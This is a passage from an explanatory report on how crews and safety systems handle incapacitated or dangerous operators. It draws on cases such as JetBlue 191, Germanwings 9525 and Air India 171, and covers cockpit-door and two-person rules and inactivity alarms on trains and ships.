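- A part-time company psychiatrist flew with him as an observer, and did so again in October.
- A company physician, who was also an authorised medical examiner, examined him and found no obstacle.
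- The head of the DC-8 pilots interviewed the physician, and the airline monitored the captain's flying for two days.
- A committee that assessed pilots heard the case, although it did not normally deal with such matters, and raised no objection.

The commission called this a fairly careful procedure. It failed because the decision relied on doctors who thought the captain was getting better and had not recognised that his schizophrenia was slowly getting worse. Having several later approvals added less protection than it might seem, because a manager or committee that accepts a medical opinion can't correct it. According to Stars and Stripes, the captain was found not guilty by reason of insanity.

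### JetBlue 191

The first officer of JetBlue flight 191 had hours to work out what was wrong with his captain. On 27 March 2012 the captain arrived late for the flight from New York to Las Vegas and missed the crew briefing. He behaved normally at first, but the Los Angeles Times article *JetBlue co-pilot tells of pilot's cockpit rant* (2012) reports that he began speaking incoherently during the climb and became more agitated as the flight went on.

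According to an FBI agent's affidavit quoted in Courthouse News' *Ranting JetBlue Pilot Faces Federal Charge*, the captain talked about his church and the need to focus, and asked the first officer to take the controls and work the radios. He then shouted at air traffic controllers, switched the radios off, and scolded the first officer for trying to use them. He said "things just don't matter" and that they were not going to Las Vegas.

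The first officer was therefore already flying the aircraft on the captain's instruction, but the captain was still in command and was stopping him from calling for help. The first officer suggested inviting an off-duty JetBlue captain on the flight to join them in the cockpit, rather than telling the captain that he was unfit. This would have given the first officer a qualified witness without forcing a confrontation.

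About three and a half hours into a five-hour flight, the captain then abruptly left the cockpit, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *JetBlue pilot indictment offers view from cockpit*. He ignored the usual security procedure, which also alarmed the cabin crew. While he was gone, the first officer had a flight attendant fetch the off-duty captain, and the two pilots locked the door. When the captain tried to get back in, the first officer ordered over the public address system that he be restrained. Flight attendants were already trying to stop him, and passengers helped them bring him down. One attendant bruised her ribs. The Associated Press (2012) reports that passengers held him, tied with seat-belt extenders, for about 20 minutes until the aircraft landed at Amarillo, Texas.

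The takeover was far easier because the captain left the cockpit, which let the first officer bring in help and close the door. The captain would have been much harder to deal with if he had stayed in his seat and insisted on his authority. The crew was also lucky to have an off-duty captain on board. He was senior to the first officer, but he was a passenger until someone invited him in, and seniority alone did not make him next in command. The first officer declared the emergency and diverted the flight.

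JetBlue's chief executive told NBC that the crew had faced "a medical situation" that "became a security situation", according to the Christian Science Monitor. The first officer didn't need to decide which it was, because the captain's words and actions showed that he should not be flying. Prosecutors charged the captain the next day with interfering with a flight crew, a charge that Courthouse News describes as highly unusual for a pilot on duty. A judge later found him not guilty by reason of insanity.

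### Horizon Air 2059

On 22 October 2023 an off-duty pilot was riding in the cockpit jump seat, a spare seat behind the two pilots, on a Horizon Air flight to San Francisco. FBI agent Simmons (2023) summarises what the pilots told police that evening in *Affidavit in Support of a Criminal Complaint and Arrest Warrant*. They had chatted with him about the weather and types of aircraft, and the pilot flying had seen "zero indication of anything wrong". Then the man threw his headset across the cockpit, said that he was not okay, and grabbed two emergency handles for shutting down the engines.

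The pilot flying seized the man's wrist. The other pilot declared an emergency, disconnected the autopilot and turned towards Portland. The pilot flying estimated that the struggle lasted 25 to 30 seconds, and that the man left the cockpit about 90 seconds after saying he was not okay. The pilots locked the door behind him. The engines never lost power, according to the airline's statement in Axios' *Pilot arrested for trying to cut engines on Alaska Airlines flight* (2023).

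The cabin crew got a call from the cockpit saying he was "losing it" and had to leave. He walked calmly to the back of the aircraft and asked a flight attendant to handcuff him, and the crew did. He still reached for an emergency exit during the descent, and an attendant put her hands over his and kept him talking. He told police he had not slept for 40 hours, had taken psychedelic mushrooms and had thought he was dreaming. According to the Justice Department, he later pleaded guilty and agreed to pay full restitution.

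Unlike the Japan Air Lines crew, this crew still had two fit pilots at the controls, so one could restrain the man while the other flew. They were also in cruise with height to spare, and he stopped resisting within half a minute. Because he had no duties on the flight, nobody had to settle who was in command. The crew had no earlier warning, so their success depended on how quickly they reacted.

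### Relieving a captain at sea

Navies have long had rules for removing a captain when no higher authority is at hand. A US Navy commanding officer's responsibility is "absolute" unless a competent authority relieves him of it, according to regulations quoted in Station HYPO's *U.S. Navy Regulations, 1990* (2021), a naval history blog post. At a planned handover, the outgoing officer assembles the whole crew and reads aloud the orders that end his command. His successor then reads his own orders aloud and takes over, so the crew know whom to obey.

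Under *Precedence, Authority and Command*, a chapter of the U.S. Navy's regulations, the executive officer, who is second in command, takes over if a ship's captain dies, becomes incapacitated or is absent. The executive officer remains in command until a competent authority relieves him or the regular captain returns. The next in line is the most senior eligible officer who regularly serves on the ship and is on board, so a visiting officer of higher rank does not qualify. On a nuclear-powered submarine, any successor after the executive officer must also hold a current qualification to supervise the propulsion plant.

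A subordinate must meet a much higher threshold to relieve a captain against his will. He may place the captain under arrest or on the sick list only in "most unusual and extraordinary circumstances". He must first get approval from naval headquarters or the senior officer present, unless the delay or some other obvious reason makes asking impracticable. The situation must allow no conclusion except that leaving the captain in command would "seriously and irretrievably prejudice the public interests".

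The subordinate must also meet five conditions:

- He is next in succession to command.
- He can't refer the matter to a superior of both officers.
- He is certain that the captain is not acting on instructions unknown to him.
- He has considered the matter carefully and investigated it as exhaustively as he can.
- He is convinced that a reasonable, prudent and experienced officer would regard the relief as a necessary consequence of the facts.

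The officer must send a complete report of the facts, his reasons and the urgency of the matter, whether or not he had approval. His decision must rest on substantial evidence and on the official views of others who are able to judge, particularly on technical questions. Anyone who advised him to act shares the responsibility and must be prepared to justify it. The regulations praise "fearless initiative" and state that they are not meant to discourage it in such cases, but their conditions might well do so.

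These conditions suit a ship, where a captain's bad decision may take hours or days to cause harm. A first officer on final approach can't investigate exhaustively or consult anyone. The condition about unknown instructions matters less in an airliner, because both pilots normally brief the same plan and have the same clearance from controllers. A captain who has changed the plan can explain why in a sentence.

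### What makes a takeover legitimate

How hard it is to balance these risks depends on how much control the subordinate takes. Taking the controls for a minute is easy to reverse. If the captain turns out to be fit, he has suffered a little embarrassment, and the crew can discuss it after landing. Shutting him out of the cockpit for the rest of the flight is far more serious and leaves the aircraft with one fewer pilot. It makes sense to require little evidence for the first and much more for the second. The naval rule has no equivalent to briefly taking the controls, because arrest and the sick list both remove the captain from duty.

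One objection is that a low threshold for taking control could set two fit pilots against each other. If both pull on the controls, they may put the aircraft in more danger than the original mistake did. This is a good reason to speak before acting, and to point to something both pilots can see, such as the altimeter reading. An unanswered callout also leaves evidence, because the cockpit voice recorder captures the lack of a reply. JetBlue's first officer had plenty of evidence of impairment, and still wanted another captain to see it for himself.

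However, a rule that requires enough evidence to protect every fit captain from a mistaken first officer would make some crews wait too long to take control. On Japan Air Lines 350, conclusive evidence of the captain's intentions came at 164 feet. On JetBlue 191, warning signs built up for hours while the captain could still have returned to the controls. Pilots also have far less time than naval officers to reconsider.

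A named person must also take command. On the JetBlue flight, the cabin crew and passengers had to choose between two people in uniform. They could act together because the first officer gave a clear order and the captain was visibly incoherent. A less obviously ill captain could have given a contrary order. If the order of succession is fixed before the flight and the first officer says aloud that they have taken command, everyone knows whom to follow, and who is responsible for landing safely and explaining the decision later.

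That explanation protects both sides. A captain who was wrongly removed needs a way to clear his name, and a first officer who acted honestly needs to know that a mistake will not end his career. In Besco's example, American Airlines protected first officers who voiced concerns, and the same reasoning applies to those who take control. The public documents on the two American flights deal mainly with the person the crew removed. The naval report also examines the subordinate's judgement, which is a better way to learn whether he acted too early or too late.

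Civil authorities don't always agree on when such an inquiry is necessary. Under Japanese rules, an in-flight illness that leaves a crew member unable to work normally is a serious incident. The Russian-based accident body responsible for the airspace where the All Nippon Airways relief captain lost consciousness decided that the event was not a serious incident and did not investigate. Japan's Civil Aviation Bureau investigated instead, with the airline's help.

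## Why do crew safeguards often fail against deliberate harm?

The crews who restrained a colleague reacted to clear warning signs, such as a captain shouting or a headset thrown across the cockpit. A pilot who plans to crash the aircraft may give no such sign and wait until the other pilot goes to the toilet. Such acts are very rare, but one can kill everyone on board, and the measures airlines take to prevent them change the routine of ordinary flights.

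### Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015 a Germanwings Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf crashed in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. BEA, the French accident investigation agency, concluded in *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016) that the co-pilot, alone in the cockpit, had deliberately flown the aircraft into the ground.

Until then the flight had been normal. The co-pilot was flying, and he and the captain had been discussing how to handle their late departure. Soon after the aircraft reached cruising altitude at 38,000 feet, the captain said he was leaving the cockpit and asked the co-pilot to take over the radio, which the co-pilot acknowledged. The flight recorders and radio recordings time what followed almost to the second.

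| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:30:08 | The captain says he is leaving the cockpit |
| 9:30:53 | The co-pilot sets the autopilot to descend |
| 9:33:47 | A controller asks which altitude the crew has clearance for, and gets no answer |
| 9:34:31 | Someone outside the cockpit requests entry |
| 9:35:32 | Knocking on the door begins |
| 9:39:30 | Violent blows on the door begin |
| 9:41:06 | The aircraft hits the mountainside |

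The two-communication rule could not have exposed the co-pilot, because he had replied properly to the last thing the captain said to him. He began the descent 45 seconds after that exchange.

People outside the cockpit noticed fairly quickly. The controller called less than three minutes into the descent, and the request to enter the cockpit came 44 seconds later, when the aircraft was still above 25,000 feet. If the captain had got back to his seat then, he would have had more than six minutes to level off. Controllers called on several frequencies, an air defence controller called on the emergency frequency, and the crew of another aircraft also called, but none of them could do anything else. The French air force ordered a fighter to launch at about the time of the crash, and it took off seven minutes later.

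The co-pilot changed the aircraft's target speed several times during the descent, which an unconscious pilot can't do. His silence alone would have been consistent with a seizure or a faint.

The pilot's instructors and examiners had judged his flying above standard. In the previous months he had flown dozens of flights while ill. Investigators interviewed pilots and instructors who had flown with him during that time, and none reported any concern about his attitude or behaviour.

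No one was in a position to see the one warning sign that morning. On the outbound flight, also while the captain was out of the cockpit, the co-pilot briefly selected altitudes far below the one controllers had assigned. The aircraft's path did not change, and the selected altitude was ordinary again by the time the captain returned. The BEA thinks this may have been a rehearsal. The aircraft was transmitting its selected altitude to the ground, but French controllers' screens did not yet display it.

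### Earlier crashes, and how certain their causes are

The BEA searched its own records and ICAO's for similar events since 1980, leaving out terrorist attacks. It found 12, seven of them fatal. The list includes events in which investigators could not rule out a deliberate act and events in which a crew member's mental disorder affected safety, so it is not a count of deliberate crashes. In one event, a flight attendant became incoherent and the aircraft landed safely.

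EgyptAir flight 990, a Boeing 767, crashed into the North Atlantic on 31 October 1999, killing 217 people. The co-pilot on duty had left the cockpit and a relief co-pilot had taken his seat. Eight minutes later the captain left too. The flight recorder then registered the autopilot disengaging and nose-down commands on the controls. The captain returned and tried to recover, repeatedly asking the relief co-pilot to "pull with me", but the controls on the co-pilot's side continued to command nose-down. The aircraft climbed for a time before its final descent. American investigators attributed the crash to the relief co-pilot's control inputs but did not establish why he made them. Egyptian authorities rejected that conclusion and blamed a mechanical fault in the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the aircraft up and down.

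LAM Mozambique flight 470, an Embraer 190, crashed in Namibia on 29 November 2013, killing all 33 people on board. The co-pilot had gone to the toilet, leaving the captain alone in the cockpit. According to the BEA's summary, the autopilot received three successive commands to descend to the ground, and the voice recorder picked up repeated knocking and calls from someone trying to get in. The summary gives no motive.

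The 1997 SilkAir crash, which killed 104 people in Indonesia, is the least certain of the large accidents on the list. Both flight recorders stopped before the aircraft began to descend, and the safety investigation found no technical problem that could explain the accident, which leaves a deliberate act possible but doesn't prove one.

A second person in the cockpit does not always prevent a deliberate crash. On the Germanwings and LAM flights, and on EgyptAir 990 if the American account is right, a pilot began the descent while alone, but two other crashes on the list happened with a colleague present. In 1994 the captain of a Royal Air Maroc ATR 42 disengaged the autopilot and steered the aircraft into the ground, and 44 people died. The co-pilot beside him could not stop him. The captain of Japan Air Lines 350 crashed even though two colleagues tried to stop him. A pilot who wants to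 crash can choose the height at which to start, and a colleague then has to recognise what is happening, overpower him and recover the aircraft in the height that remains.

### Air India 171

Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787, crashed just after take-off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. Investigators have not published a cause.

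NDTV Profit's *Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court* (2026) summarises the main findings of the preliminary report that India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau issued a month after the crash. Seconds after take-off, the fuel control switches for both engines moved from "run" to "cutoff", and the engines lost their fuel supply. On the voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other denies doing so. The bureau did not identify the speakers or establish why the switches had moved.

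That exchange could record a fit pilot discovering what a colleague had done. It could equally record two fit pilots reacting to something neither had caused, or a pilot who had moved the switches without realising it. The press has published claims about one of the pilots that the bureau has not confirmed. Prokerala's *Ahmedabad plane crash* (2026) reports that on the first anniversary the bureau said it was still analysing the evidence, and the government asked the media and the public not to draw premature conclusions.

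The captain's father has asked India's Supreme Court for an independent investigation. He alleges that officials who visited his home implied that his son had cut off the fuel. In July 2026 the bureau told the court that it had transcribed the voice recording and carried out a psychological autopsy, which reconstructs a dead person's state of mind from records and interviews. This method can show whether someone had been ill or in distress, but not who moved a switch.

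Much of the evidence will stay private. According to The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026), the bureau told the court that the law absolutely prohibits it from disclosing cockpit recordings to an outside committee or the public. The government planned to give the court the draft final report in a sealed cover, and said investigators had carried out four simulation tests that one of the petitioners had sought. Confidentiality encourages crews to accept cockpit recording, but here it also prevents the family from checking the evidence the bureau may use to judge the captain.

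In a letter reported in Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash*, the Federation of Indian Pilots asked investigators to examine a serious electrical failure and fire in January 2022 on the aircraft that later crashed. The federation did not claim that the earlier failure caused the crash, but it wanted independent specialists to examine it before anyone drew conclusions about the electrical systems. Air India replied that it had repaired the aircraft, completed all the safety tests before returning it to service and informed the regulator, according to a Kannada-language report by Asianet News.

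On 18 November 2026 the government told the Supreme Court that the investigation was almost finished and asked for an adjournment of two to three weeks. At the end of the month the final report still had no date, according to Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026).

The crash can't count as a case of deliberate harm until the bureau publishes its findings. But it shows how little a colleague can do in the first seconds of a flight, whether the cause is a deliberate act, a mistake or a fault. Both pilots were at their stations, and one questioned the loss of fuel aloud, but the aircraft was too low to recover.

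### Why medical examiners miss such pilots

If colleagues can't reliably stop a pilot who intends harm, preventing it depends on keeping that pilot off the flight. In the Germanwings co-pilot's case, several checks worked as intended and still let him fly.

Andreas Lubitz passed Lufthansa's selection for pilot training in 2008, when the company accepted 384 of 6,530 applicants after testing their personality as well as their ability. Within months he developed severe depression with suicidal thoughts and interrupted his training. The aeromedical centre declined to renew his medical certificate in April 2009 and refused again in July. Later that month, after a psychiatrist reported that the episode was over, it issued a certificate that would become invalid if the depression returned.

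Every examiner who saw him over the next five years knew about this history. They assessed his mental state in the usual way, by talking to him and observing his behaviour, and found no reason to refer him to a specialist. His certificate did not require regular psychiatric assessments or more frequent examinations. He passed his last examination in July 2014. That December he developed symptoms that may have been signs of a psychotic depression, but his next examination was not due until the summer of 2015.

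Between examinations, the system relied on the Germanwings co-pilot to report that he was unwell. EASA's *Task Force on Measures Following the Accident of Germanwings Flight 9525* (July 2015) found that examiners miss most conditions that arise during this interval unless the pilot mentions them. The BEA adds that self-reporting is least reliable for mental illness, because the illness can damage the judgement a person needs to recognise it.

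The co-pilot knew that something was wrong, since he consulted several doctors and took medication. But he had strong reasons not to tell an aviation doctor:

- He had borrowed about €41,000 towards the €60,000 that he owed for his training.
- If he became permanently unfit, the company's insurance would pay him €58,799 once. He had no cover for the income he would lose.
- In an email in December 2014 he wrote that the condition on his medical certificate was making it hard to buy more insurance.
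- He would also have lost the career he had been working towards since he was 20.

None of this explains why he killed other people, but it does explain why an examiner would probably have heard nothing from him.

Some employers reduce what workers lose by admitting they are unfit. In the French nuclear industry, the BEA reports, a worker whom doctors find unfit moves to another job on the same salary. French railways offer an unfit driver another post, though sometimes with lower pay. Aviation authorities in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States allow pilots to fly on certain antidepressants under close medical supervision, so a depressed pilot need not hide the illness or go untreated. Airlines also run confidential support schemes staffed by fellow pilots. Two were open to Germanwings pilots in 2015, and investigators found no record that the co-pilot had contacted either. These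 measures depend on the pilot taking the first step, so they are more likely to help people in ordinary distress than someone who has already decided to hide a plan to cause harm.

His doctors could also have raised the alarm. On 10 March 2015 one of them recommended psychiatric hospital treatment for a possible psychosis, and two days later signed him off work for 19 days, which included the day of the crash. The co-pilot did not send the medical certificate to Germanwings. The BEA thinks the doctors probably knew his profession, but none of them told his employer or the authorities. German rules were unclear about when public safety outweighed a patient's right to confidentiality.

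French doctors told the BEA that patients speak openly because they expect privacy, and that a doctor who breaks it can face prosecution or suspension. Ten days after the crash, France's national medical council said doctors could alert the authorities in exceptional cases, when there was a serious and imminent danger to others and they had tried everything else. A lower threshold for reporting would catch more dangerous pilots among those who see a doctor, but it might also deter some pilots from seeing one. The Aerospace Medical Association recommended clear rules for when doctors must report, and legal protection for those who do.

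Most specialists whom the BEA consulted opposed more psychiatric testing as a routine for all pilots. Acute psychosis is rare, its onset is unpredictable, and a person who is in a calm period or determined to seem well can pass a test. When the danger is rare, even an accurate test can flag mostly fit pilots. Suppose, for illustration, that one pilot in 100,000 would attempt a deliberate crash in a given year, and that a test caught nine in ten such people while wrongly flagging one fit pilot in 100. Testing 100,000 pilots would flag about 1,000 who posed no such danger, and at most one who did. Those 1,000 would have to stop flying during further checks, which would give other pilots a new reason to hide their troubles.

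The case for targeted testing is stronger. The BEA suggested more thorough or more frequent psychiatric assessments for pilots with a known history of mental illness, a group that included the co-pilot. EASA's task force recommended a psychological evaluation for every airline pilot before entering service, because some could reach the cockpit without one. It found no evidence that repeating these evaluations throughout a career added anything.

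The BEA also argued that the 1% rule is too lax for illness that might lead to a deliberate crash, because it includes a hundredfold allowance for a colleague saving the aircraft. Without that allowance, the limit would be 0.01% a year. The BEA called for a reduction of at least two orders of magnitude. There is a case for going further, because the rule also includes a tenfold allowance for the less critical parts of a flight. Dropping that too would bring the limit down to 0.001%, or one pilot in 100,000 a year. The BEA acknowledged that its target might be out of reach, and that nobody had shown that better examinations would achieve it.

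### The cockpit door

The door that kept the Germanwings captain out was a response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. ICAO's standard for large passenger aircraft requires a door that resists gunfire, grenade fragments and forced entry, and that the pilots can lock from either seat. The American officials and industry representatives who drew up the first changes judged the possible safety drawbacks small compared with the threat of another hijacking. EASA's task force found that regulators later adjusted the rules for situations such as a sudden loss of cabin pressure or the collapse of both pilots, but had never fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit.

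A cockpit door has to give final control to either the person inside or the person outside. Airliner doors have an emergency procedure that lets crew members in if the pilots have collapsed, but a conscious pilot can refuse them. If someone outside could always overrule the pilots, a hijacker could force a flight attendant to open the door. The current arrangement works well when the fit pilot is inside. On JetBlue 191, the first officer kept out a captain who had become incoherent, and the task force cited a US case from 2012 as an example of the lock's value. On Germanwings 9525, the lock kept the captain out while the first officer deliberately crashed the plane.

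A change to the door would therefore exchange one risk for another, and neither the European nor the German task force asked for an immediate one. The German group, which the transport ministry set up after the crash, suggested that designers of future aircraft consider putting a toilet inside the secure area, which would give pilots much less reason to leave it. The BEA also examined one airline's extra partition, which closes off the front galley and toilet while a pilot is out. The partition keeps passengers away from the cockpit door while it is open, but the pilot inside can still shut and lock that door, so it would not have prevented the crash.

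### Two people in the cockpit

A simpler remedy is never to leave one person alone in the cockpit. Under the two-person occupancy rule, a flight attendant or another authorised person enters whenever one of the pilots leaves. Airlines without cameras showing the area outside the door originally adopted the rule after September 2001 so that someone could check who was there while the remaining pilot stayed at the controls. Some kept the rule after installing cameras.

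Three days after the Germanwings crash, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or take equivalent precautions. Its task force endorsed the recommendation that July, citing possible safety benefits, wide adoption and public confidence. Public confidence is weak evidence that the rule works, but the task force also reported that neither EASA nor the FAA knew of any incident caused by a cabin crew member's presence in the cockpit.

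The German task force was divided over the rule. Its November 2015 report concluded that the rule increased safety and that airlines could offset any new risks, but the pilots' and flight attendants' unions suggested that it could be abolished. In July 2016 EASA replaced its recommendation with a weaker one that let each airline decide for itself after assessing the risks. Lufthansa and other German airlines dropped the rule in 2017, saying that it had not made flying safer and had created new risks, partly because of how it affected the opening of the cockpit door.

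Lufthansa's objection has some merit. The door may stay open longer while a pilot and a flight attendant change places, which an attacker in the cabin could try to exploit. More people also need access to the cockpit, and any of them could in principle be a threat. The cabin has one fewer attendant to deal with a fire or a sick passenger. But the door need not open more often, since the attendant can go in as the pilot comes out and leave as the pilot returns. Airlines can also keep the exchange short and choose who takes part.

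A flight attendant may not be able to stop a pilot determined to crash. The attendant can't fly the aircraft and may not recognise a dangerous change to the autopilot, and even two trained colleagues failed to stop the captain of Japan Air Lines 350. The two-person rule would help mainly by ensuring that someone else could open the door or call for help, and it might discourage a pilot who was waiting to be alone. The Germanwings co-pilot did wait, which suggests that being alone mattered to him, but nobody knows whether a second person's presence would have led him to give up the plan or try it another way.

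A pilot who falls ill, unlike one intent on harm, won't resist intervention. When the first officer of a Lufthansa A321 had a seizure in February 2024 and the captain could not get back into the cockpit, the autopilot kept the aircraft flying, but no conscious pilot supervised it for about ten minutes. A flight attendant in the cockpit could have opened the door at once. Spain's accident investigators, in their November 2024 report, called for airlines to reassess the risk of leaving one pilot alone.

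EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (18 May 2026) again recommends having two authorised people in the cockpit throughout the flight as the preferred approach. It cites the Lufthansa incident along with Germanwings, LAM 470 and a 2012 Transavia incident. But the stated purpose is to prevent a loss of control if a pilot left alone becomes incapacitated. EASA now justifies the rule chiefly by illness, for which the evidence of benefit is better, rather than by deliberate crashes such as Germanwings, which made the rule famous.

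EASA says the practice has not revealed risks that outweigh the danger of a pilot being locked out, based on experience in countries that require it, including the United States, China and Japan, and at European airlines that kept it voluntarily. It publishes no figures to support that comparison. Both kinds of incident are so rare that several years could pass without one whether or not the practice helped.

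A rough calculation suggests that the rule has little benefit against sudden illness. At the American rate of about 0.23 total incapacitations per million hours for an individual pilot, and with one pilot alone for five minutes on each flight, a pilot would collapse while alone about once in 50 million flights. The 54.3 million flights in DeJohn and colleagues' study would have included about one such case. The real figure is probably higher, because official records miss cases and this rate leaves out most pilots who fall asleep. Even so, the rule is worth having only if its drawbacks are also very small, so it matters how airlines carry it out.

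EASA's conditions deal with most of Lufthansa's concerns. Pilots should give notice before taking a break, and crews should keep the door open as briefly as possible. The second person should have defined duties, including operating the door, and must not sit in a pilot's seat unless qualified. A flight attendant in this role should have more than 12 months' experience with the airline and training in cockpit communication. Airlines should leave the senior attendant in the cabin to manage emergencies there, and they also have to plan for having fewer crew in the cabin.

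The recommendation is not binding, and it does not apply to aircraft with no spare cockpit seat or to flights with fewer than two cabin crew. National authorities can also exempt an airline that demonstrates an equivalent level of safety. The training EASA specifies for the second person covers "obvious pilot incapacitation". It does not cover how a flight attendant should judge whether a pilot who looks well and is calmly changing the autopilot settings intends to cause harm.

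## How well do alarms for an inactive operator work on trains, ships, cars and aircraft?

A flight attendant sitting in the cockpit can at least see that a pilot has slumped over. A train driver or ship's officer who works alone depends instead on an inactivity alarm, which warns, and sometimes intervenes, if the operator makes no input for a set time.

Most of these alarms use a timer that the operator resets by pressing a button or using a control. If the timer runs out, a light or sound prompts the operator to respond, and the warning gets stronger if he doesn't. If he still doesn't respond, the device either calls someone else or stops the vehicle.

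The designer has to decide how long the timer should run and which actions should reset it. With a shorter interval, the alarm detects a collapse sooner but interrupts fit operators more often. An easy reset action is less of a nuisance, but a drunk or half-asleep operator may also manage it.

### Trains

The simplest safeguard on a train is a foot pedal or hand control, often called a dead man's control, that the driver has to keep pressed. It has no timer, and the train brakes if the driver lets go. In one such system, described in an ATSB report on a rail accident, releasing the control opens a valve, which lowers the pressure in the brake pipe and applies the brakes.

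On 31 January 2003 a passenger train derailed at high speed on a curve near Waterfall, south of Sydney, killing the driver and six other people. The commission of inquiry found that the driver had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest, according to a summary in the catalogue Research Data Australia. Releasing the driver's pedal would have triggered the emergency brake, but the pedal detected only force, and the weight of his unconscious legs was enough to hold it in place.

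According to WSWS (2004), a socialist news site, the inquiry found that railway managers had ignored reports dating back to 1988 that the pedal might not be foolproof. Consultants and experts warned in at least three reports between 1992 and 1996 that the weight of an unconscious man's leg could defeat it. They urged the railway to add a second device that would require drivers to press a button from time to time, but the railway did not do so.

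Rail Express' *NSW State Rail failed to manage safety* quotes the inquiry's criticism that the railway relied on "accident trends" to identify the risks it needed to control. That approach suits common accidents, such as passengers falling on platforms, but a dead man's pedal is tested only when a driver collapses. Collapses are so rare that many years without an accident provide almost no evidence of whether the pedal works.

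The inquiry found simultaneous failures in the pedal, medical standards and training. The train also carried a guard, and *The Waterfall train accident* (McIntosh and Edkins, 2007) lists the working culture between driver and guard, and crew communication, as factors alongside the pedal's poor design.

A vigilance device, like the one the consultants recommended at Waterfall, requires the driver to do something repeatedly. Rutten and colleagues describe the usual sequence on trains and trams:

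1. The driver operates a switch at regular intervals.
2. If the driver misses one, a warning signal sounds.
3. If the driver still does nothing, the brakes apply automatically.

The driver has to move to satisfy a device of this kind, so a leg resting on a pedal isn't enough. But the repetition causes problems. A device that required one press a minute would need 480 in an eight-hour shift. Rutten and colleagues cite research by Foot and Doniol-Shaw (2007) on strain injuries from operating such switches repeatedly, and by Oman and Liu (2006) on automatic behaviour. A driver who has made the same movement many thousands of times may keep making it while barely awake, and the device will then register them as fit.

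Shortening the interval would reveal a collapse sooner but make both problems worse. It is better to let ordinary use of the controls reset the timer, so that a busy driver seldom has to press the switch. The driver then has to press it mainly on long, quiet stretches, where drowsiness is most likely. Even so, pressing the switch shows only that the driver can still press it, and that driver may still miss a signal.

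### Ships

On a ship, the equivalent device is the bridge navigational watch alarm. *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002), from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sets out how it should work. The ship's captain, or master, chooses a quiet period of 3 to 12 minutes. If the officer on watch does not reset the alarm within that time, the system starts giving warnings.

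| Stage | Time since last reset, shortest setting | Time since last reset, longest setting |
|---|---|---|
| A light flashes on the bridge | 3 min | 12 min |
| An alarm sounds on the bridge | 3 min 15 s | 12 min 15 s |
| An alarm sounds where the master or back-up officer is | 3 min 30 s | 12 min 30 s |
| An alarm sounds for other crew who could take action | 5 min | 14 min |

On larger ships, the installer can allow up to three minutes between the last two stages instead of 90 seconds, which gives the master more time to reach the bridge. On ships that don't carry passengers, the last two alarms may sound together.

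Several of the IMO's detailed requirements make it harder for the alarm to be reset when no fit officer is present. Holding the reset button down does not extend the quiet period, so a weight resting on it would not defeat the alarm the way the driver's legs defeated the deadman pedal at Waterfall. The officer can reset the alarm only from parts of the bridge with a proper view outside. Other bridge equipment may also reset it if that equipment can register the officer's "physical activity and mental alertness". Using a radar, for example, is better evidence of activity than of alertness.

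The alarm on the bridge should alert the officer without startling him, while the alarms elsewhere must be loud enough to wake people. The ship may also have an emergency button that sets off those alarms at once, so an officer with chest pain does not have to wait for the timer to run out.

The alarm sequence does not steer or slow the ship. A qualified person comes to the bridge, finds out what is wrong and decides what to do, so command remains with the master. But this takes time, and at 16 knots a ship travels about 1.7 kilometres before the alarm sounds in the master's cabin on the shortest setting, and about 6 kilometres on the longest. That distance rarely matters in the open sea, but it can be too far in a fjord.

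### When the alarm is off

The container ship NCL Salten ran ashore beside a house in Norway's Trondheim fjord at 5:06 a.m. on 22 May 2025. None of the 16 people aboard was hurt (Associated Press, 2025). The impact set off a clay slide, and the residents had to move out for months because the house might have slid away.

The second officer, who was on watch, admitted falling asleep but said no alarm had sounded, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025). A Norwegian inspection confirmed that the watch alarm was off. Prosecutors charged both the second officer and the captain under the ship safety law. NRK's *Kapteinen erkjenner straffskyld for grunnstøtingen i Trondheim* (2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the second officer denied negligence.

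The captain had gone off watch five hours before the ship ran ashore, but he admitted he had not made sure the alarm was on. He told the court that a problem with the ship's cargo and depth in the water had distracted him at departure, and he was still busy with it when the second officer relieved him. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Kapteinen dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtingen på Byneset* reports that the court gave him a 30-day suspended prison sentence and called the omission a clear and blameworthy departure from what it expects of an experienced captain.

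According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Grunnstøtingen på Byneset*, the captain of the NCL Salten had also taken the alarm key with him, so nobody else could switch the alarm on. The IMO standard lets only the master choose the alarm's mode and quiet period, which stops a tired officer from switching it off. In this case, the same restriction prevented the person who needed the alarm from correcting the captain's mistake. It would be safer to let any officer switch the alarm on but only the master switch it off.

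The captain's lawyer argued that the ship might have run ashore even with the alarm on, because of its speed. That depends on when the officer fell asleep and which setting the captain would have chosen. If the officer had slept for half an hour, the alarm would have sounded in the captain's cabin at least 17 minutes before the ship ran ashore. If he had fallen asleep only a few minutes before, it probably would have sounded too late. A spokesperson for the Norwegian Maritime Authority said only that the accident might never have happened if the alarm had been on.

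The IMO standard originally offered an automatic mode, in which the alarm comes on whenever the autopilot is steering. This would have spared captains from having to remember to turn it on, but the alarm switches off again when someone steers by hand. An IMO committee concluded that a ship could not use this mode and still comply with SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. Lloyd's Register, a company that inspects and certifies ships, reports that the IMO advised against using the mode until it had revised the standard. IEC's draft technical standard, *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2026), still incorporated the 2002 text of the IMO standard.

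A near miss off Denmark shows how important it is for an alarm to reach someone other than the person who is asleep. On 13 October 2024 the chief officer of the small cargo ship Kairit was on watch in a busy shipping lane. According to the official Maltese investigation, the Marine Safety Investigation Unit's *MV Kairit Final Safety Investigation Report* (2025), Swedish traffic controllers had called him earlier after he missed a turn. He answered and corrected the course, but they thought he sounded tired. At about 5:40 a.m. he sent the lookout to check the ship, sat down and fell asleep.

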